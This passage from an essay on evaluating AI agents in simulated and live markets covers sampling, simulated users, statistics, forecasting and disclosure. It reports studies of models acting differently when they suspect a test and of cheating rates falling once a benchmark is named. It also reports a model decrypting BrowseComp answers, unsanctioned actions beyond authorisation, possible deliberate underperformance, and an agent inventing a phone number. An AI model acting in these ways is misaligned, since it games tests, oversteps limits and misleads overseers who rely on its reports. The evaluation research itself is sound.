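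Volunteers are rarely typical of the people who will later use the agents. If results differ between groups of participants, the average depends on who volunteered, so the tester should report each group separately. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask an AI agent to handle retail orders. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average for these two groups would have been about 49% if nine tenths of the volunteers had belonged to the first, and 45% if the groups had been the same size. Neither average shows the 11-point gap. A tester can reweight the groups to match the intended users, but only if the trial included those groups.

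When all the agents run on one developer's models, results may vary little from run to run because copies tend to act alike, but change as soon as an outside agent joins. Testers can check for this by replacing some of the agents with another developer's, preferably ones the first developer has never trained against.

A market without cheats also looks healthy in the data. Fraud losses are close to zero, and agents believe nearly everything they hear without being harmed, because nobody is lying. To check whether the agents can handle fraud, the tester can add paid cheats or invite outsiders to break the system, as in Anthropic's newsroom test. If losses jump, they were low before because the participants were honest, not because the agents were able to protect their principals.

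### Short tests and short-lived models

A test is too short if behaviour is still changing when it ends. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) has seven language models compete to answer factual questions for ten simulated users, who drift towards whichever models have answered them correctly. Qwen3 scored highest when each model answered the questions alone, and a market share in proportion to those scores would have given it 29% of the questions. In the second half of the simulation, it received 58% of the questions if it had been available from the start, but 36% if it arrived halfway through. Ten simulated users are too few for a forecast, but a test of answer quality alone could not have shown that arriving early mattered.

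The tester can plot each measure by round and let a few markets run several times longer than the rest. OpenAI, which paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, similarly advises making tests as long and varied as real deployments.

Even a result from a long test may soon be out of date, because developers replace their models within months. In OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond what it is authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But in the simulated evaluation that AISI announced in September, Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Whether a newer model appears better or worse than its predecessors can therefore depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing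 no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

A sensible check is to rerun a small, fixed set of scenarios with every new model. Findings about causes, such as that contracts increase cooperation, need the same check on at least two successive models.

### Simulated people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers. The people and models brought the same 165 tasks to the same customer-service agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, and they complained less.

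A tester may notice this from transcripts that are uniformly long, courteous and complete. Telling the simulator to act more like a person does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, the simulator's score on their 100-point index of how closely it resembles people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They suggest running every task with simulators, having people do a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks, and checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. In September 2026, Anthropic called a test of Mythos 5.1's skill at running influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

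The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also compared simulated customers with American participants on tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had completed in three of the five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

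Part of the first gap is probably due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were only difficult. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance.

Researchers can also compare a whole simulated market with a real one. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents buy and sell datasets, and compared it with 6,826 real transactions on a platform called Ocean Protocol.

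| | Simulated market | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentration of sales among datasets (exponent)** | 2.58 | 2.30 |
| **Concentration of links among traders (exponent)** | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| **Purchases by the busiest buyer** | 10 | More than 500 |
| **Persistence of trading volume (1 is the maximum)** | 0.939 | 0.516 |

The simulation roughly matched the exponents, which describe how quickly activity falls off from the most popular datasets, or the best-connected traders, to the rest. But its buyers were unrealistic. Each could take only one action in each of 40 steps, so none could have made 500 purchases, and hardly anyone bought the same dataset twice. Busy periods also lasted too long, which Sashihara and colleagues attribute mainly to their rule that heavy trading attracts new traders. A tester who checked only the popularity of datasets would have called the simulation realistic,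 but it would have been useless for studying whether sellers treat regular customers more honestly. Similarly, in the double auctions described earlier, AI traders captured much of the available surplus, but their prices varied far more than people's.

### When an agent recognises a test

More models now show evaluation awareness, meaning that they treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from an automated audit in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, tools that read the model's internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly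 the level of American ones within months. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that awareness increased with size among 15 open models. A small model that stands in for a large one may therefore be less likely to notice the test.

As cheema points out, the 43% does not show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result. Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts earlier work in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The finding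 comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite gap when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Merely telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate in the other direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

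These findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating did give measuring behaviour as the purpose. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was also 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities rather than a test of its boundaries.

For a test of cooperation, this suggests running the same negotiation three times, once with no note, once with a note that the test measures bargaining skill, and once with a note that it measures honesty. An agent may push harder on price if it expects a test of skill, and may reveal its principal's limit if it expects a test of honesty. If the two notes produce very different results, the result without a note depends partly on what the agent guessed the test was measuring.

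Awareness of being tested mainly makes tests of propensity less reliable, because an agent that completes a task has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. But awareness can also distort measures of capability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the test's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of the search skill the test was meant to measure. An agent might also do badly on purpose if it thinks a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

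### When an agent takes a real setting for a test

Mythos 5 made the reverse mistake in the July incident, when it gave invalid reasons for believing that real people were simulated. Project Deal could easily have seemed invented to its agents, since they were trading for 69 colleagues with $100 each, one of whom wanted his agent to haggle as a cowboy. Using real goods and money therefore doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness.

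Let q be the share of cases in which an agent believes it is in a test, a its rate of breaking promises when it believes this, and b its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is then

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose an agent breaks 4% of its promises when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 10% of real deals, it will break 7.2% of its promises in the test and 18.4% in real deals. For the test to predict real behaviour, the agent has to suspect a test about equally often in both settings, but that rate doesn't have to be zero.

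Another agent might treat simulated partners as pieces in a game, and break 20% of its promises when it suspects a test and 4% when it doesn't. With the same beliefs, it would break 16.8% in the test and 5.6% in use, so the test would make it look worse than it is. But over a third of the promises it broke in use would be to real people it had mistaken for simulations, and the tester should still count those cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, advises the model to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it thinks it is being tested.

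Testers can estimate q by reading agents' reasoning, in both the simulation and the live trial, for signs that they suspect a test. This estimate is a minimum because an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

### Counting independent observations

Agents in one market affect one another's results, so they are not independent observations. A market may also have unusually good items or one agent that annoys the rest. Statisticians describe this with a within-market correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between markets. If each market has m agents, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

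D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For four markets of 69 agents and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 68 × 0.1 = 7.8. The 276 observations then estimate the overall average about as precisely as 35 independent ones would (276/7.8). If gains have a standard deviation of $10, a tester who ignores the correlation will report a margin of error of about ±$1.20, when it should be at least ±$3.30. Four markets are also too few to estimate ρ well, so the true uncertainty is even greater.

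Adding agents to the same markets hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, a market of any size is worth at most ten independent observations. Twelve markets of 23 agents also contain 276 agents, but they are worth about 86 observations. Project Deal's four runs had the same 69 principals, so they provide even less information than four separate markets would about how well such agents serve people in general.

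The figure of 35 does not apply to every question. If a tester randomly assigns two models to agents within each market, both models face the same conditions, so the effects of those conditions largely cancel out in the comparison. But if two markets have a rule against fraud and two don't, the tester has only two markets on each side of the comparison, however many agents each contains.

### Forecasting a live trial

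The most demanding check on a simulation is to use it to forecast a live trial. For the neighbourhood market, the organiser could interview the members, simulate the weekend fifty times from those interviews and write down ranges for the number of deals, the average gain and the share of deals members will reject. Someone outside the team would keep the forecast until trading ended. The organiser should also record a simple forecast, such as the figures from the previous trial, because a simulation that is no more accurate than that has added little.

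OpenAI has done something similar with its chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to predict how often each would occur after the new model's release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before they looked at the real figures, although they used a method they had updated after the release.

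Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is only limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects those differences will have a high correlation. The predicted direction of change is better evidence. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got it right in 7.

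The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. In the worst case, it predicted that a form of cheating would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had the same model regenerate its replies in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations were both correct, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, including its tools. The environment turned out to be the main cause of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. After a live trial, a market tester can do the same by simulating the trial again with the actual participants' interviews and the same models. If the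 results still differ from the trial, the error comes from the simulated market. If they now agree, the original forecast probably failed because the people who took part differed from those it had simulated.

Forecasting a negotiation is harder than forecasting one reply, because an early error changes everything that follows. A live trial is also too small to check forecasts of rare events. If each deal had a 35.2 in 100,000 risk of such an event, a market with 186 deals would produce 0.07 cases on average, so the tester would learn almost nothing from seeing none. Such a trial can check forecasts of prices, gains and rejected deals, but the tester would need records from much larger deployments to check forecasts of rare frauds.

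### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing standard tests with "open-world evaluations". These are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, which researchers run only a few times and study in detail. Kapoor and colleagues argue that standard tests can overstate an agent's abilities, because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to grade automatically. Standard tests can also understate an agent's abilities, for example when it fails only because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

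Their App Store run shows what a close reading of the logs can reveal. The run succeeded by its main measure, since Apple published the app. The agent needed help five times, but was at fault only once. The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked the researchers for help when it couldn't find its login details. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed this behavior, and a list of failures written beforehand probably wouldn't have included it.

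The tradeoff is that the method is a good deal less repeatable. At 95% confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Results may vary more between runs than between models, so Kapoor and colleagues say that these evaluations can't cleanly rank agents. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. Published logs let others check the analysis but not repeat the run.

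Open-world runs are therefore best for finding unexpected cooperation problems, which a tester can then study in a simulation, where runs are easy to repeat. OpenAI reports that when it built tests from real incidents and improved its models' results on them, the models also behaved more safely in use.

### What to disclose

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, and an account of costs alongside results. They also recommend monitoring agents during the run and rehearsing the whole procedure first, as they did twice, stopping short of submitting an app. A report on a test of cooperation also needs to include:

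- the exact models, the dates, and each agent's instructions, tools and memory
- how the organiser recruited people, how many declined or withdrew, and how results differed between groups
- which participants, goods and payments were real, and how closely any simulated people matched real ones
- what the agents were told about the test, and how often their reasoning mentioned one
- the number of separate markets or negotiations as well as the number of agents, with an estimate of the correlation within them
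- every run, including failed and interrupted ones, and every occasion on which a person stepped in
- any forecast made beforehand, with the simple forecast it had to beat
- harm and near misses, including those that affected people outside the test.

Interviews and messages may contain private details, so an organiser can't always publish complete logs. Removing names may not be enough if neighbours can identify one another from details such as their furniture. The organiser can instead let outside researchers read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, if the participants have consented.

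The report should also say when readers should not rely on its conclusions. For the neighbourhood trial, the organiser might write that the results apply to agents running on the named models and trading household goods worth up to $60 among neighbours. They do not cover professional dealers, more valuable goods, markets that last for months or any model released since the trial.
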